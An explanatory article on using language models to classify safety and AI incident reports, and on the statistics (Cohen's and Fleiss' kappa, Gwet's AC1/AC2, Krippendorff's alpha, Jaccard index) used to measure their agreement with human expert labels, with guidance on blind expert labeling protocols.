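# Agreement between language-model labels and human experts in classifying safety incidents

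## How language models are used to classify safety incidents

An incident report is a written account of an event that caused or could have caused harm, such as a pilot's description of a near collision, a nurse's note about a wrong dose, or a newspaper article about a chatbot that falsely accused a man of murder. Organisations that collect these reports sort them using a taxonomy, which is a fixed set of categories with definitions. The category a report receives is its label. People did this sorting by hand for decades, but large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, now do some of it, especially for reports about AI itself. The resulting counts are published as findings about what goes wrong, how badly and why. Anyone who relies on those counts needs to know how closely the model's labels match those human experts would have chosen.

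### Who collects reports, and why they sort them

Aviation and medicine have long collected incident reports. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. In England, hospital staff record patient safety events in a national NHS service. The best-known taxonomy for accidents is the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed for US naval aviation. Investigators have since applied it to rail, shipping, medicine and other fields. It sorts human causes into four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that made it more likely, the supervision behind it, and the influence of the organisation.

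Collections of AI incidents are newer and draw mostly on the news. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive in which human editors group articles, court filings and other documents into one entry per event. Its entry numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026, with 148 entries added since the start of May, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository began in 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and is now an open resource.

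*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, uses language models to classify events in the news. A commercial news service first groups articles into events. A small model discards events that appear irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles, so an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are classified as hazards. From about 1,000 AI-related events a day, the monitor identifies between 10 and 30 incidents and hazards.

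These collections define "incident" differently. The OECD's definition requires actual harm, while the AIID's also includes near harm (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). The same near miss can therefore be an incident in the AIID and a hazard at the OECD.

Paeth, Atherton and colleagues argue in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that a collection of incident reports helps prevent repeats only to the extent that people can use its descriptive data to search and analyse it. Some taxonomies classify incidents by cause and others by harm, and a database can use several at once. Classifying incidents by hand takes a lot of work, however. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database (AIID) held more than 750 incidents, and human annotators had applied its two most prominent taxonomies to 214 and 188 of them.

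That backlog is the main reason to automate classification. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) described a tool that runs every AIID incident through a language model. He also favored automation because a model can re-sort old records whenever someone revises a taxonomy, which makes collections with incompatible categories comparable. The tool grew into the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which covers 1,600 incidents according to its home page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

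### Single-choice, ordered and multiple-label taxonomies

Taxonomies differ in what kind of answer they call for, and the difference affects what counts as a mistake.

In a single-choice taxonomy, every report gets exactly one category. For example, the model must assign each report in the tracker to one of seven risk domains, which include discrimination and toxicity, misinformation, malicious actors, and AI system failures. A report about a chatbot that invents a crime and attributes it to a real person could reasonably go under misinformation or AI system failures. Because only one category is allowed, two careful people can understand the report in the same way and still classify it differently.

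The categories in an ordered taxonomy form a scale. For example, the tracker rates harm severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), separately for ten types of harm such as physical injury, financial loss and privacy infringement. The size of an error matters on such a scale, since rating a 3 as a 2 is a smaller mistake than rating a 5 as a 1. In early spot-checks, Mylius estimated that roughly 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

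A multiple-label taxonomy allows a record to belong to several categories at once. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) uses one with 32 subcategories to classify how companies, courts and regulators respond to AI incidents. Each record can receive up to five labels. If a company shuts down a chatbot, investigates the cause and publishes its findings, the record is labeled as a restriction, an investigation and a disclosure. A rater (the person or model assigning labels) can then be partly right, for example by choosing two of those three labels and adding one that does not belong.

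### One report's way through a pipeline

The study by Popchanovska and colleagues describes its steps in enough detail to trace a single record, AIID-00986, from the news to a chart. The record concerns ChatGPT's false statement that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence.

The researchers took 9,705 entries from the AIID, AIAAIC and OECD collections and represented each by one news article, which for the AIID was the first one linked to the incident. This leaves out any response to an incident that only a later article reported. They did not remove duplicates across the three collections, so one event can count two or three times. The OECD collection can also contain duplicates of its own, because the OECD adds articles to an event for only four days and warns that later coverage is likely to become a separate event. The sample also includes only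 incidents that a journalist wrote about. In the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) expect prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting to be overrepresented.

GPT-5-mini, a language model, read each article and extracted the actions that anyone had taken in response to the incident. It returned "No mitigation taken" for 2,803 entries, which were excluded from the analysis. A different model compared the output for 100 articles with their full text and judged 325 of the 375 extracted statements (86.7%) faithful. Most of the unfaithful statements had lost a hedge or an attribution, so an allegation or a promise could read like a fact. The errors were concentrated in articles in languages other than English. The article about the Norwegian man also mentioned that Apple had suspended a news summary tool in the United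 Kingdom, an action unrelated to ChatGPT. GPT-5-mini presumably listed that suspension too.

**Prompt.** The prompt is the written instruction that the model receives with each report. In this study, the classification prompt gave the 32 subcategory names, some general rules and an output format, but left out the definitions and the rules for borderline cases. The model had to distinguish subcategories such as "System and Feature Restrictions" and "Incident Response and Recovery" by their names alone. Including the definitions would not have resolved every case, because the written guidance conflicts in places. One rule puts a regulator's fine under legal and regulatory actions, while a worked example also gives such a fine a financial label.

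GPT-5-mini then read the list of actions, without the article, and chose the labels. It gave the Norwegian record a label from the category of corrective and restrictive actions, although the article reports no restriction of ChatGPT. Other records fit no category well. In one, a company executive answered a protester with "I heard your protest, thank you", and the model classified the record as denial. Nine AIID records were also lost because the model's output had an inconsistent format.

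The 1,127 remaining AIID records had 4,218 labels. The researchers had added nine subcategories to an existing MIT taxonomy and wanted to know how common these were. The new subcategories made up 36.9% of all labels, and 80.5% of records had at least one of them. Both figures are correctly calculated, but both include the wrong label on the Norwegian record.

Published charts and percentages don't show the individual records behind them. An older page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* listed 51% of reported incidents as intentionally caused. That figure describes a model's labels on incidents that somebody reported and an editor accepted, not AI harm in the world. Atherton and McGregor caution against using incident counts as safety rates without a measure of exposure, such as how many people use a system. The tracker's makers likewise ask readers to treat its trends as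 indicative. Such caveats are not always repeated when the numbers are reused. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), which also describes a small comparison of model labels with expert ones, mentions the use of the tracker's numbers in the 2026 World Disasters Report and in *Time* magazine.

### Sensitivity, specificity, precision and prevalence

Four quantities describe how a model's labels for one category compare with the correct labels. In an invented example, a model sorts 1,000 reports, and the category of interest is malicious use.

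| | Report belongs in the category | Report does not belong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model puts it in | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Model keeps it out | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

- Prevalence is the share of all reports that truly belong to the category: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of the reports belonging to the category that the model puts there: 80 of 100, or 80%.
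- Specificity is the share of the reports not belonging to the category that the model keeps out: 855 of 900, or 95%.
- Precision is the share of the reports the model puts in the category that belong there: 80 of 125, or 64%.

A chart built from these labels would show malicious use at 12.5%, a quarter above the true 10%, although the model labels 935 of the 1,000 reports correctly. The 45 reports wrongly labeled as malicious use outnumber the 20 that the model missed because 900 reports fall outside the category and only 100 belong in it.

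Precision also depends on prevalence. If only 20 of the 1,000 reports concerned malicious use, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would find 16 of them and wrongly label 49 others as malicious use, so its precision would fall to about 25%. Precision measured on one collection is therefore a poor guide to precision on another with a different mix of incidents.

The columns of the table depend on each report's correct category, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers instead use a reference label from a human expert or a group of experts, so any mistakes the experts make also affect the four quantities.

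### Reliability, accuracy and the validity of a finding

Researchers need separate evidence to show that a model agrees with humans, that its labels are correct, and that a trend in those labels is real. Papers on automated labeling often treat these three claims as one.

Reliability is the extent to which different raters, whether experts or models, give the same report the same label. Researchers measure it by having raters label the same reports and computing how often their labels match, sometimes correcting for chance with a statistic such as kappa. Accuracy is the extent to which the labels are right, given what happened and the taxonomy's definitions. A finding drawn from the labels, such as that companies seldom deny responsibility for AI failures, is valid if it is true of the world.

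Agreement directly measures only reliability, but it also limits how accurate raters can be. If two raters choose the same category for 70% of reports, and each report has one right category, then at least one of them is wrong on every report in the other 30%, and their average accuracy cannot exceed 85%. Agreement does not guarantee a minimum accuracy, because raters can choose the same wrong category, which happens easily when they share a source of error. To test their labels, Popchanovska and colleagues had two people label 300 records without seeing the model's choices or each other's. Both worked from the same prompt as the model, without definitions, and from the extracted lists of actions instead of the articles. A person who saw Apple's suspension on the Norwegian man's list would have had good reason to choose a restriction label, and the result would have counted as agreement.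 The researchers acknowledge that their test measures how consistently people and the model read the category names, and does not establish that every classification is correct.

Accurate labels do not guarantee a sound conclusion. In the same study, between 3.3% and 4.4% of records, depending on the collection, had a label for avoidance or denial. Even if all those labels were correct, they would not show that companies rarely avoid responsibility, because journalists seldom have anything to report when a company stays silent. Inaccurate labels can also still reveal a real trend. If a model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same from year to year and are better than chance, the labeled share of a category will rise when its true share in the collection rises, even if the labeled share is wrong every year.

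## Statistics for measuring agreement

When two raters label the same reports, their labels can be counted in a table, with one rater's categories as rows and the other's as columns. An agreement statistic reduces that table to one number. Common statistics differ in what they treat as agreement and how much of it they attribute to chance. When one category dominates the reports, two of these statistics can give values of 0.26 and 0.95 for the same labels.

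### Exact agreement and Cohen's kappa

Exact agreement is the number of reports to which both raters gave the same label, divided by the total number of reports. It works for any set of categories and needs no explanation, so it should always be reported. However, raters who ignore the reports will still agree some of the time. If two raters each put a random half of the reports in one of two categories, they will agree on about 50% of them. If each puts a random 80% there, they will agree on about 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). An exact agreement of 70% would therefore be respectable in the first case but barely better than chance in the second.

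The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for this. The statistic that Cohen (1960), in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, introduced is

kappa = (A − E) / (1 − E)

where A is exact agreement and E is the agreement to expect from two raters who label independently of each other but keep their own overall proportions. To find E, multiply the two raters' shares for each category and add up the products. The denominator is the room between chance and perfect agreement, so kappa is the fraction of that room that the raters filled. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

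Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters using unordered categories. It treats every disagreement as equally serious, and for a taxonomy with many categories, its single figure can hide one very unreliable category among several good ones. The usual remedy is to treat each category as a yes-or-no question and compute a separate kappa for it. However, most individual categories are rare, and kappa's best-known problem is that it can be low for a rare category even when the raters agree on almost every incident.

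### The same exact agreement in a common and a rare category

Suppose two raters read 200 reports and decide whether each one is a case of malicious use. The table shows two invented collections of reports. In both, the raters disagree on ten reports, five in each direction.

| | Common category | Rare category |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters put it in | 95 | 2 |
| Only the first rater does | 5 | 5 |
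| Only the second rater does | 5 | 5 |
| Both keep it out | 95 | 188 |
| Exact agreement | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| AC1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Agreement on positive cases | 0.95 | 0.29 |

Exact agreement is the same in both collections because it depends only on the number of disagreements, which is ten in each. Kappa differs because it also depends on E, the agreement expected by chance. In the first collection, each rater put half the reports in the category, so E is 0.50 and kappa is 0.45 / 0.50, or 0.90. In the second, each rater put only seven reports, or 3.5%, in the category, so E is 0.035 × 0.035 + 0.965 × 0.965, or 0.932. Two unrelated raters who used the category at that rate would match on 186 or 187 of the 200 reports. These two matched on 190, so kappa is only about 0.26.

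Agreement on positive cases excludes the reports that both raters left out of the category. It is twice the number of joint positives, divided by that number plus the disagreements. In the rare category, each rater picked seven reports and only two were the same, so agreement is 4 / 14, or 0.29. Agreement on negative cases, calculated the same way, is 0.97.

AC1 comes from the statistician Kilem Gwet. In the version that Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, derives, the formula has the same shape as kappa but a different chance term:

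AC1 = (A − G) / (1 − G)

With two categories, G is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of cases that a rater puts in one of the categories, averaged over the two raters. With q categories, G is the sum of p(1 − p) over all of them, divided by q − 1. Gwet assumes that raters know the answer for most cases and guess only on the rest, so chance agreement can arise only where at least one rater guessed. A random guess between two categories produces agreement half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the labels are spread across the categories. He takes an even split as a sign of frequent guessing, because random guesses would produce one, and a lopsided split as a sign of little guessing. The labels in the rare collection are lopsided, so G is only 0.068 and AC1 stays at 0.95.

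A safety analyst could use the labels in the first collection with some confidence. In the second, the raters agree that nearly all the reports are about something other than malicious use, but they mostly disagree about which reports do involve it. Each rater picked seven, yet the second rejected five of the first rater's seven, so matching totals do not show that the raters agree. The 0.29 is also very uncertain, since it depends on only two reports that both raters labeled as malicious use. A sensible next step is for experts to examine all twelve reports that either rater picked.

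A model that placed none of the 200 reports in the category would match the first rater on 193 of them, more than the second rater did. Its AC1 would be 0.96, but its kappa and its agreement on positive cases would both be 0.

### Is a low kappa for a rare category a defect or a fair warning?

Statisticians have argued for decades about cases where kappa is low even though agreement is high. Domenic Cicchetti and Alvan Feinstein called this a paradox, and Gwet treats it as a flaw in the formula. In his example, two raters classify 125 people for the presence of a trait. Both find it in 118 people and they disagree about the other seven, so their agreement is 94.4%. But Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa that uses the average of the two raters' shares for each category, is −0.03. Gwet considers such values difficult to justify.

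Gwet argues more generally that kappa depends on the prevalence of a trait among the cases as well as on the raters' skill. If two raters make independent errors and each has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, their exact agreement is 90.5% at any prevalence. Under Gwet's equations, however, their kappa is 0.81 if half the cases have the trait and 0.25 if 2% do, a fall of more than two thirds with no change in the raters' accuracy. In his simulations with a prevalence of 95% and raters who guessed on 5% of cases, kappa averaged 32% to 39% below the true reliability, while AC1 was within 1% of it.

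In *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, Vach and Gerke (2023) defend kappa's low values. High exact agreement is easier to reach when one category dominates, so in their view a good measure should fall as prevalence moves away from one half. Kappa does fall, whereas AC1 rises. They trace this difference to G, or 2p(1 − p), which Gwet calls a probability of chance agreement. For two independent raters with the same overall proportions, G is the probability that they disagree. In the rare collection above, E (the probability that they agree by chance) is 0.932 and G is 0.068, which add up to 1.

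AC1 can be high even when two raters agree as little as possible given how often they use each category. If each puts 90% of cases in the same category, they can disagree on at most 20% of cases, so their exact agreement is at least 80%. Vach and Gerke calculate that at this minimum AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. AC1 can also be close to 1 when the raters' decisions are unrelated. For two unrelated raters who each pick 3.5% of reports, it would be 0.93, only slightly below the 0.95 in the example. Vach and Gerke also point out that Gwet's simulations defined "true" reliability using the same model of guessing from which he derived AC1, so it is unsurprising that AC1 came closest.

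Both sides are partly right, because one is concerned with the raters' skill and the other with the quality of the labels. The two raters with 95% sensitivity and specificity are equally skilled at any prevalence, so kappa is the wrong statistic for comparing their skill across two collections. But precision falls with prevalence. At a prevalence of 2%, only 28% of the incidents that such a rater puts in the category belong there, so the labels for that category are poor even though the rater is good. A low kappa is therefore a fair warning to anyone who uses the labels to count or investigate rare incidents. Gwet's own example supports this reading. His two raters agreed that 118 people had the trait, but they never agreed that someone lacked it.

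A second peculiarity of kappa, which gets less attention, is that for the same exact agreement it is slightly higher when raters use a category at different rates. This happens because E depends on each rater's own proportions and is lower when those proportions differ. If all ten disagreements in the rare collection ran in one direction, kappa would rise from 0.26 to 0.27, even though one rater would then pick twelve reports and the other would pick only two.

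### Ordered categories

For ordered scales, such as severity ratings from 1 to 5, Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, extended his statistic to give partial credit for near misses. Each possible pair of ratings receives a weight, which is 0 when the ratings are identical and grows with the distance between them. The formula is

weighted kappa = 1 − (weighted disagreement observed) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance)

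where each of the two quantities is the sum, over all pairs of ratings, of the weight times the share of reports with that pair. Linear weights equal the number of steps between the ratings. Quadratic weights equal the square of that number, so the disagreement between 1 and 5 weighs 16 times as much as the one between 2 and 3. The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses the quadratic version for severity and for the risk levels of the EU's AI Act, and exact agreement for its unordered taxonomies.

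The same ratings can produce very different values of kappa depending on the weights. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) gives the counts for two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, who classified the same 149 patients as certain, probable, possible or doubtful cases of multiple sclerosis. They chose the same category for 64 patients, or 43%. Ordinary kappa is 0.21, kappa with linear weights is 0.38 and kappa with quadratic weights is 0.52. The last figure alone does not show that the neurologists disagreed about most of the patients, or that the one in Winnipeg called 84 of them certain and the other only 44. Because a rater who is always one step too low can still have a high weighted kappa, reports should also include exact agreement and the proportion of cases each rater put in each category.

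AC2 is the weighted counterpart of AC1, which Gwet develops in a handbook chapter, *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*. It weights agreement rather than disagreement, giving 1 to identical ratings and smaller values to near misses. The weighted share of agreement replaces exact agreement A. The chance term becomes the sum of p(1 − p) over the categories, multiplied by the sum of all the weights in the table and divided by q(q − 1). Without partial credit, the weights sum to q and the formula reduces to AC1. AC2 also has AC1's weakness that it can be high when nearly all ratings fall in the same category.

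### Skewed ratings in a radiation-oncology study

The case for AC1 and AC2 is strongest when ratings bunch at the top of the scale, as ratings of quality tend to do. Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, gave four language models the background narratives of 19 published incidents from a US reporting system for radiation therapy. Each model wrote a root-cause analysis of each incident, explaining the underlying failures that led to it. Five medical physicists, two per case, then rated the analyses without knowing which model had written each one. Although the physicists were rating analyses rather than labeling incidents, the statistical problem is the same.

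The physicists scored qualities such as relevance and logical reasoning from 1 to 5. The models' average scores were high, from 3.76 to 4.92. When most scores are 4 or 5, two physicists will often match by chance, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, can be near zero even if they never differ by more than a point. Wang and colleagues chose AC2 for this reason, citing the narrow range and skewed distribution of the scores. AC2 ranged from 0.59 to 0.71.

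They also published the uncorrected figures, which make the coefficients much easier to judge. The two physicists gave the same score in only 43% to 51% of cases, depending on the quality being rated, and were within one point of each other in 76% to 83%. This supports the study's statement that large differences were uncommon. But the physicists gave so few low scores that their ratings hardly vary, so neither these figures nor any coefficient can show that they could tell a good analysis from a mediocre one.

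The physicists also recorded whether each analysis contained fabricated or unsupported information. They agreed on 78.9% of the analyses, with an AC1 of 0.62. According to counts reconstructed from the study, both physicists found a fabrication in 17 of the 76 analyses, neither did in 43, and only one did in 16. Kappa is between 0.52 and 0.55, depending on how many of those 16 each physicist flagged. It is only modestly lower than AC1 because fabrications were not rare. Agreement on positive cases is 0.68, meaning that when one physicist reported a fabrication, the other did too about two times in three. This is probably the most useful figure for deciding whether a single reviewer is enough.

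### Three or more raters, and missing labels

Joseph Fleiss published the standard extension to several raters in 1971. Fleiss' kappa has the same form, (A − E) / (1 − E), but A is now the average agreement between pairs of raters. If four raters label a report and three choose the same category, three of the six possible pairs agree, so the report scores 0.5. A is the average of these scores over all reports. E is the sum of the squares of each category's share of the labels, pooled across raters. With two raters the result is Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, though the difference is usually tiny. When Popchanovska and colleagues computed pooled versions of both for their response labels, the two values differed by less than 0.001.

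Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of labels for every report, ignores the order of categories, and falls for rare categories just as Cohen's does. It also treats the raters as interchangeable, which is a problem when comparing a model with experts. With three experts and a model, three of the six pairs are pairs of experts, so a fairly high Fleiss' kappa for all four may come mostly from agreement among the experts, even if the model often disagrees with them. It is better to compute one value for the experts alone and then compare the model with each expert separately. Gwet notes that Fleiss' original variance formula assumes no agreement beyond chance, which makes it unsuitable for confidence intervals.

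In practice experts run out of time and reports go unlabeled. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, handles any number of raters and any pattern of gaps:

alpha = 1 − (disagreement observed) / (disagreement expected by chance)

A small invented example shows the steps.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report 1 | malicious use | malicious use | malicious use |
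| Report 2 | system failure | system failure | none |
| Report 3 | malicious use | system failure | system failure |
| Report 4 | system failure | none | system failure |
| Report 5 | malicious use | none | none |

The calculation excludes report 5 because it has only one label and so no pairs to compare. Ten labels remain, four for malicious use and six for system failure. The observed disagreement is the share of disagreeing pairs within each report, averaged over the reports, with each report weighted by its number of labels. Only report 3 has any disagreement. Two of its three pairs disagree, and it has three of the ten labels, so the observed disagreement is 0.3 × 2/3, or 0.20. The expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the ten are different, which is (2 × 4 × 6) / (10 × 9), or 0.53. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20 / 0.53, or about 0.63. For an ordered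 taxonomy, the same calculation uses distances between categories instead of simple disagreement.

Alpha has the same prevalence problem as kappa. For the rare category in the 200 reports, both are 0.26. Alpha is also calculated as if missing labels were unrelated to the reports' content. If experts skip the reports they find hard, alpha measures their agreement only on the easier ones.

### Multiple labels for one report

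When a report can have several labels, two raters seldom choose exactly the same set. The two people who labeled 300 records for Popchanovska and colleagues chose identical sets for only 81. Unlike exact agreement, the Jaccard index gives credit for partial overlap. It is the number of labels both raters chose divided by the number of different labels at least one of them chose. If one rater assigns restriction, investigation and disclosure, and the other assigns restriction, investigation and a fine, they share two labels out of four, and the index is 0.5.

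The Jaccard index can be summarized over a collection of records in two ways. The mean index averages the values for each record, so every record has equal influence. The pooled index divides the total number of shared labels by the total number of labels chosen, counting a label once per record even if both raters chose it, so records with more labels have more influence. Suppose that on one record each rater chose a single label and the labels differ, and on another both chose the same five. The mean index is 0.50 and the pooled index is 5/7, or 0.71. A study should specify which it used. For the two annotators here, the results were close, at 0.68 and 0.66.

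The Jaccard index ignores labels that neither rater chose, which is a considerable advantage with a long taxonomy. With 32 subcategories and 300 records, each annotator made 9,600 yes-or-no decisions. The two agreed on about 95% of them, mostly because neither had chosen the label. However, the index doesn't correct for chance, and it gives a missing label the same weight as an extra one. Common labels also dominate the pooled version. Calculating a separate kappa for each subcategory addresses some of these problems. For three or more raters, *Measuring agreement among several raters* generalizes Fleiss' kappa to multiple labels. It likewise recommends checking the value for each category, because the overall value can hide a paradoxically low one.

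### The Landis and Koch labels

Most papers that report a kappa call it "moderate" or "substantial". These words come from Landis and Koch. In their scale, a kappa below 0 is poor, 0 to 0.20 is slight, 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and 0.81 to 1 is almost perfect.

Landis and Koch chose these boundaries to have consistent wording for discussing the two neurologists. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" but useful as benchmarks for that example, and they did not study what happens to patients or anyone else when agreement falls below a given level. The scale has since become a convention. The MIT AI Risk Initiative presents it as the usual way to interpret quadratic weighted kappa, and Popchanovska and colleagues use it to describe a pooled kappa of 0.76 between their two annotators as substantial. The same annotators had a kappa of 0.17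 for one of the 32 subcategories, Conflict of Interest Protections.

The scale's label depends on the choice of weights, even for the scale's original data. The agreement between the neurologists on the Winnipeg patients is fair with no weights or linear ones, and moderate with quadratic ones. The label also depends on prevalence. The two raters with 95% sensitivity and specificity are in almost perfect agreement when a category covers half the reports, and in fair agreement when it covers 2%. The scale is even less suitable for AC1, which is nearly always higher than kappa. Vach and Gerke calculated an AC1 of 0.76 at the lowest agreement mathematically possible, which would count as substantial on the scale, and they argue that nobody should use the scale for AC1.

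A more basic problem for safety work is that the scale is the same whatever the labels are for. According to the statistics guide *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, how much agreement is good depends on how the assessment will be used. A fair amount of random disagreement is acceptable in labels for a yearly chart of broad risk domains. If a label determines whether anyone investigates a report of a dangerous device, the main concern is the share of dangerous reports that the rater misses, which can be high even when kappa is "substantial". An organization has to choose its own threshold, preferably before it sees the results, based on the consequences of missed reports and false alarms.

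### Choosing a measure

The table gives a reasonable default statistic for each kind of taxonomy. Each statistic is best reported with exact agreement, or with the share of identical label sets when incidents can have multiple labels.

| Taxonomy | Two raters | Three or more raters |
|---|---|---|
| Single-choice, all categories fairly common | Cohen's kappa | Fleiss' kappa, or Krippendorff's alpha if labels are missing |
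| Single-choice, with a rare category that matters | Kappa and agreement on positive cases for that category; AC1 as a supplement | Fleiss' kappa or alpha for that category, and agreement on positive cases for each pair of raters |
| Ordered | Weighted kappa, with the weights specified, and the share of ratings within one step | Krippendorff's alpha with ordered distances |
| Ordered, with ratings bunched at one end | AC2 and weighted kappa, and the share within one step | AC2 and alpha with ordered distances |
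| Multiple-label | Jaccard index, and kappa for each category | Jaccard index for each pair of raters, and Fleiss' kappa for each category |

*Computing Chance-Corrected Agreement Coefficients (CAC)* (Gwet, 2019) documents a free package for the statistical language R that covers the kappas, alpha, AC1 and AC2, so researchers have the software to report more than one of them.

Whichever statistic a study reports, it should also include the full table of counts in the paper or its appendix. For a single-choice or ordered taxonomy, a reader can calculate any of the two-rater statistics from the counts, but can seldom recover the counts from a coefficient alone. With seven risk domains, the table has 49 numbers. When records can have multiple labels, four counts per category are enough to calculate each category's kappa and the pooled Jaccard index. The mean Jaccard index and the share of identical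 label sets require each rater's labels for every record, which a study can publish as a data file. Popchanovska and colleagues print the four counts for all 32 of their subcategories. For Societal Impact Assessment, the model and one of the annotators agreed on 93.3% of the 300 records, with a kappa of 0.61, just inside the range that Landis and Koch called substantial. According to the counts, both chose the label for 18 records, the annotator alone chose it for another 20, and the model alone never did. Anyone who used the model's labels to find such assessments would miss more than half of the records this annotator identified.

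## Collecting expert labels that are independent of the model

A comparison between a model and experts is only as good as the experts' labels. Experts disagreed about the causes of incidents long before language models existed, especially when they had to identify the causes themselves from an account of an accident. Their labels are also much less useful as a check on the model if the experts see its answers first.

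### How consistently people coded incidents before language models

Most of the evidence concerns HFACS, the four-level taxonomy of human causes. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell reviewed 14 papers published between 2001 and 2014 in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* and found that most reported acceptable reliability. Two of the three reviewers had developed HFACS. Coders in such studies also usually had a fairly easy task, because investigators had already identified the causal factors and the coders only had to categorize each one.

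In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016), 125 safety professionals attended a two-day workshop and then classified 95 causal factors from real industrial accidents, five for each of the 19 HFACS categories. Based on Krippendorff's alpha, the researchers considered the taxonomy reliable. But every category was equally common in the test, unlike in any real collection, and participants did not have to decide what had caused each accident.

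Agreement was much weaker when people worked from a full account. The US Department of Defense uses a version of HFACS with 147 detailed codes below the main categories. *HFACS with an additional level of granularity* (O'Connor, 2008) reports a study of this version with 123 naval aviators training as safety officers. Each aviator read about one of two real accidents and marked the codes that applied. Their course included 25 hours on human factors and aerospace medicine, with two of those hours for practice with the taxonomy.

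O'Connor measured agreement on each code with a statistic called r<sub>wg</sub>, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that random answers would produce. For a yes-or-no code, it is approximately (2p − 1)², where p is the share of raters who said yes. It is 0 when the raters split evenly and 1 when they are unanimous. O'Connor treated 0.6 as the threshold for substantial agreement, which requires about 89% of the raters to give the same answer.

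None of the codes that at least half the aviators selected reached that threshold. The airplane accident had seven such codes. The most frequently selected, a breakdown in visual scan, was chosen by 78% of the aviators but had a value of only 0.29. According to the study's tables, about three quarters of the codes that most aviators rejected did reach the threshold. This is the prevalence problem again, since most of the 147 codes are plainly irrelevant to any given accident.

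Two psychologists with experience of accident investigation had also settled on a reference list of codes for each accident, with 21 codes for the airplane accident. Compared with chance, the aviators agreed with them significantly more often on six of the 21 and significantly less often on eight. For instance, only about one aviator in ten chose the code for a directed violation.

Later results are mixed. In *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, O'Connor, Walliser and Philips had 22 military officers code an incident from an interview with someone involved in it. The mean Fleiss' kappa was 0.75 and, as with the aviators, agreement was high on the factors that had not contributed. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, a study in military air traffic control, tested both controllers and human factors specialists. It found low agreement within each group, even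 on the main categories, so neither knowledge of the job nor knowledge of human error was enough to produce consistent labels.

A published agreement figure for HFACS cannot serve as the human baseline for a new study, because agreement depends on the categories, the reports and how much of the analysis the raters have to do themselves. Researchers need to measure the baseline on the same reports that they give the model.

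### Steps of a sound protocol

The codebook defines each category and gives rules for choosing when two seem to fit. Lv, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) Applications in Transportation Human Factors* that one factor can overlap the individual, supervisory and organizational levels, which may make coding less consistent. For example, if a nurse sets a pump wrongly after her manager has left her alone on a double shift, one coder will record an unsafe act and another poor supervision. A rule such as "choose the cause closest to the harm" will make their labels comparable, though it won't settle which cause matters more.

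The codebook also needs an option for reports that do not contain the answer, so that annotators do not have to guess. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* taxonomy, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology applied to AI incidents, has a field for whether harm occurred or was a near miss. Annotators chose "unclear/unknown" in that field for 44 of 100 incidents.

Raters need practice on reports that will not be part of the test. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside incident reporting, tested whether language models could assess chatbot replies to people with symptoms of psychosis. The researchers wrote 19 messages from imagined users and set three aside for practice. The raters tried the assessment criteria on these three, and the researchers rewrote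 the definitions that led to poor agreement.

After that, the codebook should stay fixed. If experts revise a definition because they disagreed about the test reports, those reports become practice reports, and agreement on them will look better than it would on new ones. For the same reason, researchers should adjust the model's prompt using only the practice reports.

The expert and the model should receive the same codebook and the same version of each report. If the model reads a summary and the expert reads the original article, a mismatch could come from either the summary or the classification, and nobody can tell which. If both read the summary, as in the incident-response study, the comparison tests only the classification and cannot detect errors in the summary. A study whose model works from summaries therefore also needs a second, smaller sample that experts label from the original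 sources, to test the whole pipeline.

**Blind labeling.** Experts should not see the model's labels or each other's. The reports should also be in random order, with some from each of the model's categories. If they are sorted by the model's category, or if the model marked all of them as malicious use, an attentive expert will soon guess the model's labels even if they are hidden.

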